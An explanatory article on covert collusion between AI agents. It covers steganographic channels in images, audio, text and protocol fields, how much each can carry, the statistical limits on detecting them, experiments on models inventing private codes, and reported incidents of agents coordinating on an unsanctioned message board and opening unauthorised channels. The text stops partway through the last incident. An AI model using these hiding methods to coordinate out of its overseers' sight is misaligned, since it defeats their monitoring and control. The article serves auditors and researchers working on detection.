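# Secret collusion between AI agents through images, audio and text: how messages are hidden and how to detect them

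## What secret collusion is and what it requires

Secret collusion between AI agents is coordination that the agents' overseers have not allowed and that the agents' visible messages do not reveal. An agent here is an AI model that acts over several steps, uses tools and may exchange messages with other agents. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent is negotiating with a supplier's sales agent, and the manufacturer has told its agent to withhold the highest price the company would pay. The purchasing agent sends a bar chart of the parts it expects to need each month. Nobody specified the colours of the bars, and the agent uses one of four colour schemes to signal which range the price ceiling is in. The sales agent recognises the scheme and quotes just under the ceiling. An employee who compares the chart with the order book finds nothing wrong, because every figure is correct.

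Researchers study cases similar to this invented one. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, consider a personal assistant that can read its user's health records and hands a routine task to another company's cloud agent. A compromised or colluding assistant could convey whether a record contains a particular diagnosis while the cloud agent completes the task as usual. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, describes a procurement platform on which competing suppliers' agents agree on who wins each round. Each bid looks defensible on its own, and the platform's operator cannot inspect the suppliers' models.

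### Steganography, encryption and open coordination

The chart is an example of steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking image, recording or text to conceal that the message exists. The original is called the cover, and a cover with a message hidden in it is called a carrier. Steganalysis means testing whether an image, recording or text contains a hidden message.

Encryption hides a message's content, but anyone who intercepts the message can still see that it exists, so an overseer can demand the key or forbid encrypted messages. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) models networks in which agents may encrypt freely as long as the monitor can decrypt their messages. A monitor is any person, program or AI model that checks the agents' messages or actions.

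Agents may also openly exchange material that no person can read, such as the lists of numbers that models use to encode images internally. The overseer then knows that the agents are communicating and that the meaning is unclear. The same is true of slang. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), researchers at the AI lab Emergence found that agents had developed shared terms and obscure phrases unprompted, but those phrases were not hidden.

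Agents can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error, learned to collude without an explicit communication channel. A search for hidden messages would find nothing in such a case, so an auditor would have to examine the agents' behaviour.

Agents can also collude through messages that anyone who finds them can read. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). *'Oh my god!': 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports more than 70,000 messages on that board in a week and quotes posts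 in ordinary English. A separate investigation, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 agent posts on a small public wiki. It uses "collude" for cooperation that gains the agents an advantage on their task in a way their developers did not intend. Both cases fit that description, and in both the messages could be read without steganalysis.

### The prisoners' problem

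In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described what became the standard scenario for studying hidden messages. Two accomplices are held in separate cells and can exchange letters only through the warden's agents. The warden expects them to plan an escape, so they may send only letters that the warden can read in full. The warden also hopes to deceive them with a forged letter. The prisoners agree to have their letters read but insist on a way to check that each one is genuine, and they can use this check to hide a message.

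*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the puzzle to plans for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which a "host" would hold a key to the other side's encrypted reports and could confirm that each contained the agreed content and nothing else. In the paper's simplest example, every report has two possible encrypted forms, and both decrypt to the same correct text under the host's key. The sender transmits one form for a 0 and the other for a 1. The host decrypts the report, finds what it expected and passes it on. The receiver, who also knows the two secret encryption keys, encrypts the report again with each and sees which result matches. This reveals one bit that the host never saw. Simmons named this route the subliminal channel. If the parties set aside r bits for proving that a message is genuine, hiding l bits leaves only r − l for that purpose.

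A sender with N equally acceptable ways to convey the same visible content can hide up to log₂ N bits in the choice among them. For example, choosing among four colour schemes for a chart can hide 2 bits, which is enough to indicate one of four price ranges.

### The confinement problem, and what a learning agent changes

A decade before Simmons, Butler Lampson of Xerox approached hidden messages as a computer security problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that belongs to someone else. The program's owner has to receive a bill, but the customer wants to be sure that the owner does not receive the data as well. The program could leak the data by writing it to a file or encoding it in the amount on the bill. It could also vary its use of the machine, so that another program could read a signal from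 the changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the system. The term "covert channel" now covers any route that carries information nobody meant it to carry, including timing, ordering and the colours of the chart. Channels of Lampson's narrower kind still occur. *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts an OpenAI experiment of October 2026 in which two agents on separate virtual machines exchanged information through a side effect of shared hardware.

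Total isolation would solve Lampson's problem, but a program that can't call on anything else is of little use. His main remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. With a purchase order, for example, the customer computes the bill from the vendor's published terms, and the vendor can only accept or refuse it. Where masking is impractical, the customer can limit a channel's capacity, the number of hidden bits it can reliably carry per message or per second. Lampson thought a suitably restricted bill would leak a few bits or tens of bits.

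*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) examines how these remedies fare when the confined program is an agent that learned its behaviour from experience. Masking requires a specification from which the customer can work out the correct output, and a learned agent has no complete specification. Many different charts would serve the purchasing task equally well, and an outsider cannot tell which of them an honest agent would have sent. That leaves the cap on leaked bits, which is the capacity per message times the number of messages. The cap is reassuring for an ordinary program, because such a program does not favour one fragment of a record over another. An agent that reasons about its receiver can use the same few bits to leak whatever does the most damage, such as whether a borrower is likely to default. If both sides already recognise which question matters,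 the channel only has to carry the answer, which may take a single bit.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which is enough for a cap on bits to still cap harm: the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared background that would make the damaging question obvious to both, or the cap is below the entropy of the most damaging answer (the average number of bits needed to convey it). The last condition is very hard to meet for yes-or-no facts. An answer that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, but a diagnosis that applies to one patient in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so even a cap of a tenth of a bit per patient would be too high. Where the harm is spread across a long record, ordinary caps work much as Lampson intended.

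More capable models may also make better monitors. Schroeder de Witt argues that better monitoring mainly reduces the number of bits that get through, and that this number no longer tracks harm. This seems right for secrets that fit into a bit or two, but the note contains no experiment that tests whether colluders or monitors gain more as models become more capable.

### The conditions for secret collusion

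Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended. Collusion is secret when agents use steganography to hide it in channels that look innocuous. Auditors will want to interpret this definition broadly, to include timing and other covert channels that don't require altering a message.

The agents must have a common interest in colluding. Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective J into a primary goal g, such as closing deals, and a term h for the conditions on reaching it, such as penalties for breaking rules, so that J = g + h. Write f for regular behaviour, c for open collusion and s for secret collusion. Collusion helps with the goal whether or not it is secret, so g(s) = g(c) > g(f). Only collusion that the monitor notices brings a penalty, so h(s) = h(f) > h(c). It follows that J(s) is larger than both J(f) and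 J(c). (The paper also concludes that J(f) > J(c), which holds only if the penalty exceeds the gain.)

Suppose each of the two negotiating agents scores 10 for an honest deal and 14 for a collusive one, but loses 6 if the monitor notices the collusion. Open collusion then scores 8, because the monitor notices it, while secret collusion scores 14 if it stays hidden. If the monitor has a probability p of noticing the hidden signal, secret collusion scores 14 − 6p on average, which beats honesty whenever p is below two-thirds. The agents don't need to intend to deceive, as Motwani and colleagues stress. Training that rewards a badly specified objective is enough, so an auditor can look for secret collusion without first settling what the agents intended.

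The agents also need a hidden channel, which exists when the mutual information I(m; m̂) between the hidden message m and the receiver's estimate m̂ is above zero. This means that the receiver does at least somewhat better than guessing.

The receiver can read a hidden message only if both agents share a convention for interpreting it. The sales agent has to know that the colours matter and which scheme stands for which price range. According to Motwani and colleagues, the two sides must settle on a set of possible hidden messages, a rule for encoding them and a rule for decoding them, all without discussing it openly. A secret key or a codebook would supply these. Two copies of the same model might also arrive at a convention independently, because the same choice may stand out to both (game theorists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point). A shared history can be enough too.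 Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that some pairs of agents came to share private meanings through repeated interaction alone, with fixed parameters and no codebook. The absence of a key or codebook from the logs is therefore only weak evidence that agents are not colluding.

Finally, there must be a monitor that the agents want to keep unaware, or they would have no reason to hide anything. A passive monitor reads the messages, and a stronger one can also inspect the agents' internal states. An active monitor can insert its own messages or alter the agents' states. Ghanem points out that when the agents have different owners, each owner can look inside only its own agent. It can see the other agents' messages, tool calls and timing, but often not all of those. Certifying each agent separately does not make up for this limited view. In *Open Challenges in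 Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026) argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that their coordination may be indistinguishable from benign interaction even to someone who sees every message.

### Measuring how well a message is hidden

A monitor that has to classify a chart as innocent or not can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alarm over an innocent cover. A false negative is a carrier that the monitor lets through. The cryptographer Christian Cachin treated the monitor's task as a statistical test between two probability distributions, P_C for innocent covers and P_S for carriers, and measured the security of a hiding scheme by the relative entropy between them:

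D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over all possible covers x. D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they differ more. For example, if innocent charts are blue half the time and green half the time, but carriers are blue 68% of the time, D is about 0.1 bits.

This number limits every possible detector. A detector reduces each chart to a yes or a no, and no processing of data can increase the relative entropy between two distributions. With α for the false-positive rate and β for the false-negative rate, this means that

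α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D

If a detector never raises a false alarm, α is 0 and the first term vanishes, leaving log₂(1/β) ≤ D, or β ≥ 2^(−D). If D is 0.1 bits, the detector misses at least 2^(−0.1), or about 93%, of carriers. If it is allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent charts, it still misses at least about 83% of the carriers. A 7% chance of discovery would not deter the two negotiating agents, because their expected penalty is 0.4 points and their gain is 4.

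Inspecting more messages can make detection easier, because the values of D add up when the messages are independent. Fifty charts at 0.1 bits each give 5 bits, and the lowest possible miss rate drops to about 3%. An actual detector's miss rate may be much higher. When D is exactly zero, the scheme is perfectly secure, and inspecting any number of messages is no better than guessing.

Cachin's measure is hard to apply to language models because it requires P_C, the distribution of innocent messages. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that no such distribution is known for the models' reasoning, and that collecting one would require first removing the steganographic examples, which the auditor cannot yet identify. They propose comparing how much a message helps its receiver with how much it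 helps a similar agent that does not know the secret convention. Pandey and colleagues add that private information may still have leaked even when observed messages match expected ones perfectly, because the monitor does not know which private facts lay behind which message.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. In an experiment by Pandey and colleagues with a small language model, a monitor that knew how the sender chose its messages reached 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of sixteen, while general-purpose monitors stayed near 0.5. AUROC does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold an auditor uses, so Ghanem fixes that rate in advance, at one in a hundred or one in a thousand. At those rates, a monitor that checks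 70,000 innocent messages one at a time, about as many as the Hugging Face agents exchanged, would raise about 700 or 70 false alarms respectively.

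## Listing the channels and measuring what each can carry

A feature of a message can work as a hidden channel only if one agent can vary it and another can observe it. An auditor can list the channels by checking both conditions for each feature of what a sender produces. The purchasing agent in the earlier example can vary the chart's colours, bar order, caption wording, file name and sending time, and the sales agent can observe all of these. If a program between them redraws every chart in one standard colour scheme, the auditor can remove colour from the list.

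### Drawing up the list

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) divides an agent's output at each turn into five channels: message text, metadata, data passed to tools, timing, and actions in its environment. A monitor that reads only the message text does not cover the other four.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026), which describes a filter for agents' outgoing messages, lists 16 places where an agent can hide bits. Text can contain invisible characters, or letters from another alphabet that look the same as Latin ones. A sender can also choose between synonyms, or between one space and two. In JSON, a text format programs use to exchange labelled fields, the order of the fields can vary without changing the meaning. With images, a sender can change the low-order bits of the colour values, which have too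 little effect for the eye to notice, or vary an image's overall brightness or the order of images in a batch. Recordings can contain tones too high for people to hear, or audible tones that represent data. The size of a message and the time it is sent can carry bits too.

An auditor will need to add to Metere's list. File names, creation dates and other metadata can carry signals. Few people examine the final digits of ordinary numbers, so a supplier's bid of $10,412.37 could carry a signal in the 37 cents. Agents may also communicate without exchanging messages, by reading and writing the same files or databases, and the signal may take a long time to arrive. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks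 later.

The receiver's tools determine what it can observe. An agent that can run code on an image file can read every bit of it, while a model that sees only a shrunken copy probably cannot recover the low-order bits.

### What A2A and MCP let agents send

Two open standards now define much of what agents can send. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects independent agents to each other (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). In practice they overlap, because an agent that receives a task over A2A often calls MCP tools to carry it out, and a tool can return material that another agent wrote.

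Version 1.0 of A2A dates from March 2026. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, the protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the sender learns nothing about its model, memory, tools or plans. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a message consists of parts, each of which holds text, raw bytes, a link to a file or any JSON value. A part can also have a file name and free-form metadata, and the message has its own metadata. Raw bytes can encode an image, a recording or the latent representations covered in a later section.

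The sender also creates an ID for each message. In Ghumare's sample code, ordinary software generates this ID at random and the model cannot influence it. An agent that writes its own client code could choose the ID, so the list of channels depends on the agent's permissions as well as the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's *Tools* (2026) allows a tool result to contain text, images, audio, links, embedded files and any JSON value. Optional annotations give the intended audience, a priority and the time of the last change. The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027.

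Some of MCP's rules also narrow the hidden channels. For example, servers should list their tools in a fixed order. The stated reason is efficient caching, but a server that could list 20 tools in any order could hide up to 61 bits in that order. A tool may also come with a schema, a formal description of the fields in its results. The server has to follow the schema, and the client should check that it did. However, a schema for a weather report may still allow extra fields unless it forbids them, and it may accept a temperature with a dozen decimal places. Auditors should check schemas for gaps like these, where data could be hidden.

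Large files may soon bypass the Model Context Protocol's own messages. Under a draft extension that the project described in November 2026, a client sends the tool a large file's type and size, and the file itself goes straight to its destination. An auditor who kept only the protocol's log would not have the file's contents. The draft lets a tool require a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which the auditor could use to confirm that a stored copy matches the original.

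### How much each channel can carry

A choice among N options can carry at most log₂ N bits, as with the chart's colour schemes, so an auditor can calculate the most each channel can carry by counting its options. A 1024 by 1024 image has 1,048,576 pixels with three colour values each, and hiding one bit in each value gives 3,145,728 bits, or about 390 kilobytes. Eight images can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, so their order can carry at most about 15.3 bits. The table lists these and several other examples.

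| What the sender varies | Example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-order bit of each colour value | One 1024 × 1024 image | 3,145,728 bits |
| Lowest-order bit of each sound sample | One minute of speech at 16 kHz | 960,000 bits |
| Message ID | One ID in a common random format (UUID version 4) | 122 bits |
| Order of fields | Ten JSON fields | 21.8 bits |
| Time of last change | Any second of one day | 16.4 bits |
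| Order of images | Eight images | 15.3 bits |
| Final digits of a price | Any number of cents | 6.6 bits |
| Overall brightness | Eight distinguishable levels | 3 bits |
| Wording | Four equivalent sentences | 2 bits |
| Time of sending | Four distinguishable delays | 2 bits |

The capacity of free text is harder to calculate because the options change with every word. The most a text can hide is roughly the number of tokens (the words or word fragments a model produces one at a time) multiplied by the average entropy of each choice. If that average is 2 bits, a 200-token message can hide up to about 400 bits.

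When the sender can make the choices independently, the ceilings add up, so the ceiling for a message with an image, ten fields and a chosen sending time is the sum of all three. A real channel usually carries less than its ceiling. Converting an image to JPEG or compressing a recording destroys many of the low-order bits. Using a channel's full capacity may also make the messages look less like innocent ones, which raises the relative entropy D and makes them easier to detect.

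### How much gets through

Mutual information, which is above zero whenever a hidden channel exists, also measures how much the receiver learns. Write X for the hidden bit that the sender transmits and Y for the bit that the receiver reads. Then

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where p(x,y) is the probability that the sender transmits x and the receiver reads y. If what the receiver reads has nothing to do with what the sender transmitted, p(x,y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero and nothing gets through.

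The formula becomes simpler when the sender transmits 0 and 1 equally often and the receiver misreads either one with the same probability p:

I = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A receiver that is right 90% of the time has p = 0.1 and H(0.1) = 0.47, so it gains about 0.53 bits for each bit sent. At 99% accuracy it gains 0.92 bits, at 60% only 0.03, and at 50% nothing. A receiver that is always wrong gains a full bit, since it can reverse every answer. If noise flipped 10% of the hidden bits in the image above, suitable error correction could still get about 1.67 million bits through.

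To measure a channel, Metere embeds random bits in messages, passes them through the system under test, and has a decoder that knows the convention try to recover them. Metere then calculates I(X;Y) from the full table of sent and recovered bits, subtracts a standard correction for small samples, and sets any negative result to zero. For 200 trials with two possible values on each side, the correction is typically about 0.004 bits. Putting the decoder's accuracy into 1 − H(p) would overstate what gets through a closed channel, because a decoder that guesses 200 random bits can easily get 53% of them right by luck, which the formula converts to a leak of 0.003 bits. An auditor would need several thousand trials to detect a real leak of a thousandth of a bit per message.

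Such a test gives a minimum for the capacity, because it measures one way of encoding and decoding. Metere tried fifteen encoders, and even if all of them had leaked nothing, a sixteenth still might. Counting the options gives a maximum. The true capacity lies between the two, and for wording the gap can be very wide.

Honest messages also reveal information, and an auditor should not count that as a leak. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* therefore measures leakage as the conditional mutual information I(S; T | A), which is how much the full transcript T reveals about the hidden information S to someone who already has the permitted task information A. Suppose the price ceiling is equally likely to be in any of four ranges, the permitted order figures narrow it down to two, and the chart's colours settle which one. The colours have then leaked 1 bit, although the sales agent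 has learned 2 bits in all. It is important to measure the whole transcript because a sender can spread information over several fields so that no single field reveals it.

### How much collusion needs

How much capacity the agents need depends on what they want to send. A company's records on 50,000 customers, at 200 bytes each, would take 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, and planning a complicated operation falls in between. If the Hugging Face agents' 70,000 messages averaged 100 characters, and if English carries roughly 1 bit of information per character, their week of planning comes to about 7 million bits. The next table shows how many hidden signals of different kinds each task would take.

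| Hidden content | Size in bits | Images, using low-order bits | Orderings of eight images | Choices among four sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | 80,000,000 | 26 | 5.2 million | 40 million |
| A week of planning | 7,000,000 | 3 | 458,000 | 3.5 million |
| Encryption key | 256 | 1 | 17 | 128 |
| Which of four suppliers should win | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Bid low" or "approve this" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

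Suppose an auditor limits all the channels combined to 1 bit per message, and an agent sends 1,000 messages a day. The agent would need 219 years to leak the database and 19 years to send the week of planning, but only about six hours to leak the key and one message to send "bid low."

A capacity limit is therefore a good defence against bulk theft and against joint operations that need long discussion, provided that it covers the images and recordings. For keys and passwords, its effectiveness depends on how long the secret stays useful. If the company replaces its key every week, the agent has 7,000 messages in which to leak it, so the limit has to be below 256 / 7,000, or about 0.04 bits per message. In practice it should be even lower, because leaking part of a key makes the rest easier to guess.

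Limits of this kind do little against collusion over a single decision, for the reason Schroeder de Witt gives, and adding noise only delays it. A receiver that reads each signal correctly 60% of the time can be right about 90% of the time by taking a majority vote over 41 repetitions, which take about an hour to send at 1,000 messages a day. Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, and aims only to make it infeasible to leak keys, credentials or customer records at a useful rate. Price-fixing can require even less, because once the suppliers' agents have agreed to take turns winning, they can continue for any number of rounds without sending another hidden bit.

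For harms of this size, it is more useful to examine what information the sender has and what the receiver can decide. A sender that doesn't have the price ceiling cannot leak it, and a hidden "approve this" is less useful to a receiver that cannot approve a payment alone.

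## Testing whether agents can form a private code and whether they hide coordination unasked

A channel's capacity limits what agents can send through it, but they must also be able to agree on a code and be inclined to use it. An auditor can measure ability by asking two agents to communicate privately and counting how often the receiver gets the message. To measure inclination, the auditor gives the agents a task where secret coordination would help them, doesn't mention coordination, and observes what they do. Results on one test are a poor guide to results on the other, because an agent that writes an excellent code on request may never write one unprompted.

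### A guessing game with ten images

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether agents can form a private code by having them play a referential game, a set-up that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A sender and a receiver see the same ten images in different orders, so the sender can't identify an image by its position. The experimenters tell only the sender which image is the target. The sender writes a short description, and the receiver chooses the image that seems to fit. Blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The game suits the study of private codes because experimenters can score it without understanding what the agents write.

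The players were GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 4 Maverick, all vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They received instructions but no extra training. The images were flags, everyday photographs, or computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Each score is an average over 300 rounds, which keeps its standard error below 3 percentage points.

In the "natural" condition, the sender described the target in ordinary language, sometimes under a word limit. In the "efficient" condition, it first invented a concise code for the ten images. In the "covert" condition, it invented a code that the receiver should understand but an outsider should not. The receiver either got the sender's code or invented its own from the same images without seeing the sender's. An overseer, a model of the same type as the receiver, saw the images and the description but not the code, and read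 the description as ordinary language.

Using plain descriptions, two copies of GPT-4o found the right flag 78% of the time with a one-word limit and 97% of the time with a 100-word limit. Under the one-word limit, GPT-4o also invented words without being asked. It used them for 46% of the flags and 64% of the scenes of shapes, and labelled some photographs with compounds such as "Surfdog". When it could use two words, it invented almost none. An auditor who finds strange vocabulary in agents' messages should therefore check for a length limit before suspecting a secret code.

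Codes designed only to be short were also partly unreadable to outsiders. GPT-4o pairs using an efficient code identified 89% of flags from descriptions about ten characters long, compared with 79% in ordinary language. A receiver that did not know about the code scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on shapes.

The table gives the results for covert codes. Each cell lists the percentage of correct choices for flags, photographs and shapes, in that order. The last row averages the six pairings of different models.

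| Sender and receiver | Shared code | Separately invented codes | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in both roles | 98 / 97 / 85 | 71 / 60 / 56 | 53 / 48 / 25 |
| Qwen2-VL in both roles | 72 / 44 / 45 | 59 / 42 / 38 | 26 / 15 / 21 |
| Pixtral in both roles | 80 / 72 / 47 | 62 / 71 / 42 | 22 / 12 / 12 |
| Two different models | 77 / 59 / 45 | 32 / 15 / 20 | 27 / 17 / 18 |

### Why copies of one model understand each other

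The middle column, which matters most to an auditor, shows that two copies of GPT-4o that had each invented a code alone still agreed on the right flag 71% of the time. Across all three kinds of image, same-model pairs with separate codes averaged 56% and mixed pairs 22.5%. The overseers watching the mixed pairs averaged 20.5%, so a receiver running a different model from the sender had almost no advantage over an outsider. Mixed pairs rose to 60% when the experimenters gave the receiver the sender's code, which suggests that they could use a shared code well enough but did not invent the same one independently. Carmeli and colleagues attribute the advantage of same-model pairs to their shared internal representation of the images.

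These scores can be converted into bits. If the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other nine images, a receiver with accuracy p gains

I = log₂ 10 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 9

bits per message, where H is the function from the previous section. For flags, a GPT-4o receiver gained about 3.1 bits with a shared code and 1.5 bits with a separately invented one. The purchasing agent in the earlier example needs 2 bits to signal one of four price ranges, so it could do that in two messages to a copy of itself, with no prior agreement.

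The overseer gained about 0.8 bits, so GPT-4o's covert code did not hide its meaning well, partly because the codes kept pieces of English. Llama 4 Maverick described a person hitting a baseball as "Hum-Neb-Act-Hit-Out-Vel-Kri", where "Hum" means human and "Out" means outdoors. Fifteen people tried to read GPT-4o's covert descriptions of flags without the code and were right 31% of the time. The four models averaged 33% on the same task.

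A real auditor could do better than this overseer, which nobody had told about the code. The receiver with a separately invented code had only the images, the description and an instruction to devise a code, none of which was secret. An auditor could give all three to another copy of the same model, which should score about as well as the receiver did. If two agents share a convention only because they are the same model, it offers little protection from an overseer who runs that model and suspects a code. A convention based on a key or a private history would protect them better, because the overseer's copy would not have that key or history.

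The experiment tested whether agents could share a convention but did not require them to hide that they were using one. A message such as "r2c2 k8c4" is plainly in code. When Carmeli and colleagues compared collections of 256 messages, they could distinguish the invented codes from ordinary descriptions by word frequencies alone. Agents using steganography would have to share a convention while writing text that looks normal, which is harder.

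Pairs of Pixtral models scored close to 10% on flags when they used plain language, but 62% when they used covert codes that they had invented separately. Because they did so badly at the game in plain language, they may have been picking up some clue other than the code. An auditor who sees this pattern should check the set-up before drawing conclusions.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than the ones companies now deploy, so their scores are best treated as a minimum for what current agents can do. Stronger models may also be better overseers, so the gap between receiver and overseer may not be the same for current models. The test also used only ten images, and an agent with thousands of possible messages would need a much larger code.

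### Hiding messages in ordinary text

Motwani and colleagues ran one of the earliest broad tests of steganographic ability, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. Two copies of GPT-4, without communicating, chose the same encoding and decoding scheme about 56% of the time when the schemes were simple and 16% when they were complex. When a sender and receiver had to coordinate through ordinary-looking text without alerting an overseer, they succeeded about 26% of the time. Older and smaller models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, generally did worse. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures were probably enough to contain the models of that time, but that evaluators needed to keep measuring steganographic ability because it had risen so quickly with GPT-4.

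They found that GPT-4 could not carry out standard secret-key encryption unaided but could encrypt when it had a tool for running code. Deployed agents usually have such tools, so an auditor who tests a model without them may underestimate what the agent can do.

In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues tested the frontier models of the time for early signs of steganography. According to a summary by Dineen and colleagues, the work showed that language models can hide information in ordinary text when prompted, even if nobody supplies a code. The test counted a transmission as a failure whenever the receiver could not reconstruct the original message. Most studies in this field use the same kind of end-to-end score, which limits how far an auditor can trust a low result.

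### Why an end-to-end score can understate ability

An end-to-end score combines the abilities of two agents. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

P(success) = P(encoded) × P(decoded | encoded)

If a sender hides its message correctly in 60% of texts and the receiver can read 30% of those, the pair scores 18% on the test. With a receiver that reads 95% of the correctly encoded texts, the same sender would score 57%. An auditor who saw only the 18% score might conclude that the sender is poor at hiding messages.

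*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are small models by current standards. Each sender received a private message, one of six encoding rules, and an everyday task such as giving travel advice. The senders wrote 400 texts for each combination of model and rule, or 7,200 in total. A receiver using the same model was given the rule and tried to recover each message. Separately, an ordinary program was given the message and checked whether a fixed set of procedures could reconstruct it from the text.

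In 168 texts, the program found the message that the receiver missed. These were only 2.3% of the total, so the average error in the end-to-end score was small. The true number of such texts may be higher, because the program could recognise only the patterns its designers had thought of.

The error was large for some receivers. Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 texts, in which the pattern of word lengths encoded the message. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku recovered one. An auditor who used only Claude Haiku as the receiver would have reported that these texts carried almost no hidden information.

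Much of this difference came from not knowing where to look. On another set of 72 texts, all written by Gemini, Claude Haiku recovered 5 messages without instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols and 57 with them. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 16 to 30. Two colluding agents could give each other similar help through a codebook or a shared history, so failure in a single test without such help is weak evidence that a pair could not communicate after some practice.

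The senders also hid messages in ways the experimenters had not expected. The encoding rules specified how to transform the message but often not how the result should appear in the text. In 706 texts, the program could reconstruct the message from word lengths or the first letters of words, although the instructions had not called for those patterns. Gemini wrote 675 of these texts. Under the rule for binary code, the program's original version searched for written-out binary digits and found none in Gemini's 400 texts, but Gemini itself recovered the message from 331 of them. Tailor and colleagues found the additional patterns only after examining the texts. To check for coincidence, they applied the same procedures to 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and found no matches.

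End-to-end scores can also overstate how much information a channel carries. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts. Gemini still returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole message in 49 texts, Gemini returned the new one 48 times. It was evidently reading the text, but it probably corrected unlikely spellings to familiar words, as a person might read "ne" as "me". When a test uses common words, the score will therefore include some information that the receiver supplied itself, a problem that random strings avoid.

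These measurements don't cover detection. A message that a receiver can recover may still be obvious to a monitor, so an auditor also needs to count how many carriers a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Hidden signals that nobody asked for

In the tests so far, researchers told the models to communicate privately. Hidden signals can also arise without such instructions, when they make it easier to reach a result that training rewards. A well-known early case, from 2017, is CycleGAN, a program that converts images from one style to another. Its training rewarded it for turning an aerial photograph into a street map and then reconstructing the photograph from the map. A street map omits most of what the photograph contains, so the program hid the missing detail in the map as changes too faint for people to notice. It did this without being asked to hide anything and without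 any concept of an overseer.

Mathew and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), where hidden signalling emerged between agents as a by-product of the pressure to score well. According to Dineen and colleagues, this could happen even with the models' parameters fixed, while separate models studied labelled results and rewrote the acting agents' instructions. An auditor should therefore treat any automatic process that revises prompts as a form of training. Dineen and colleagues themselves observed private meanings that can develop from feedback on the agents' shared success alone, even when the sender is told to keep the information confidential.

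In each of these cases, the reward depended on information the receiver was not supposed to have. An auditor can check for this before running any test by asking whether the receiver would score higher if it knew what the sender must withhold. For example, if a company rewards its purchasing agent for the number of deals it closes, and the supplier rewards its sales agent the same way, both agents gain when the sales agent knows the purchasing agent's price ceiling. Rewarding the purchasing agent for money saved instead would remove much of that common interest.

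Whether an agent hides coordination depends on opportunity as well as reward. In a case study by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 withheld insider information as instructed until it and the user had background knowledge in common that the overseer seemed to lack. It then passed the information on in coded form.

### The Hugging Face message board

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents opened a channel that nobody had authorised, in the largest known case of its kind. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in the store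 and that other agents could see the folders' names, so it used a folder name to ask for help.

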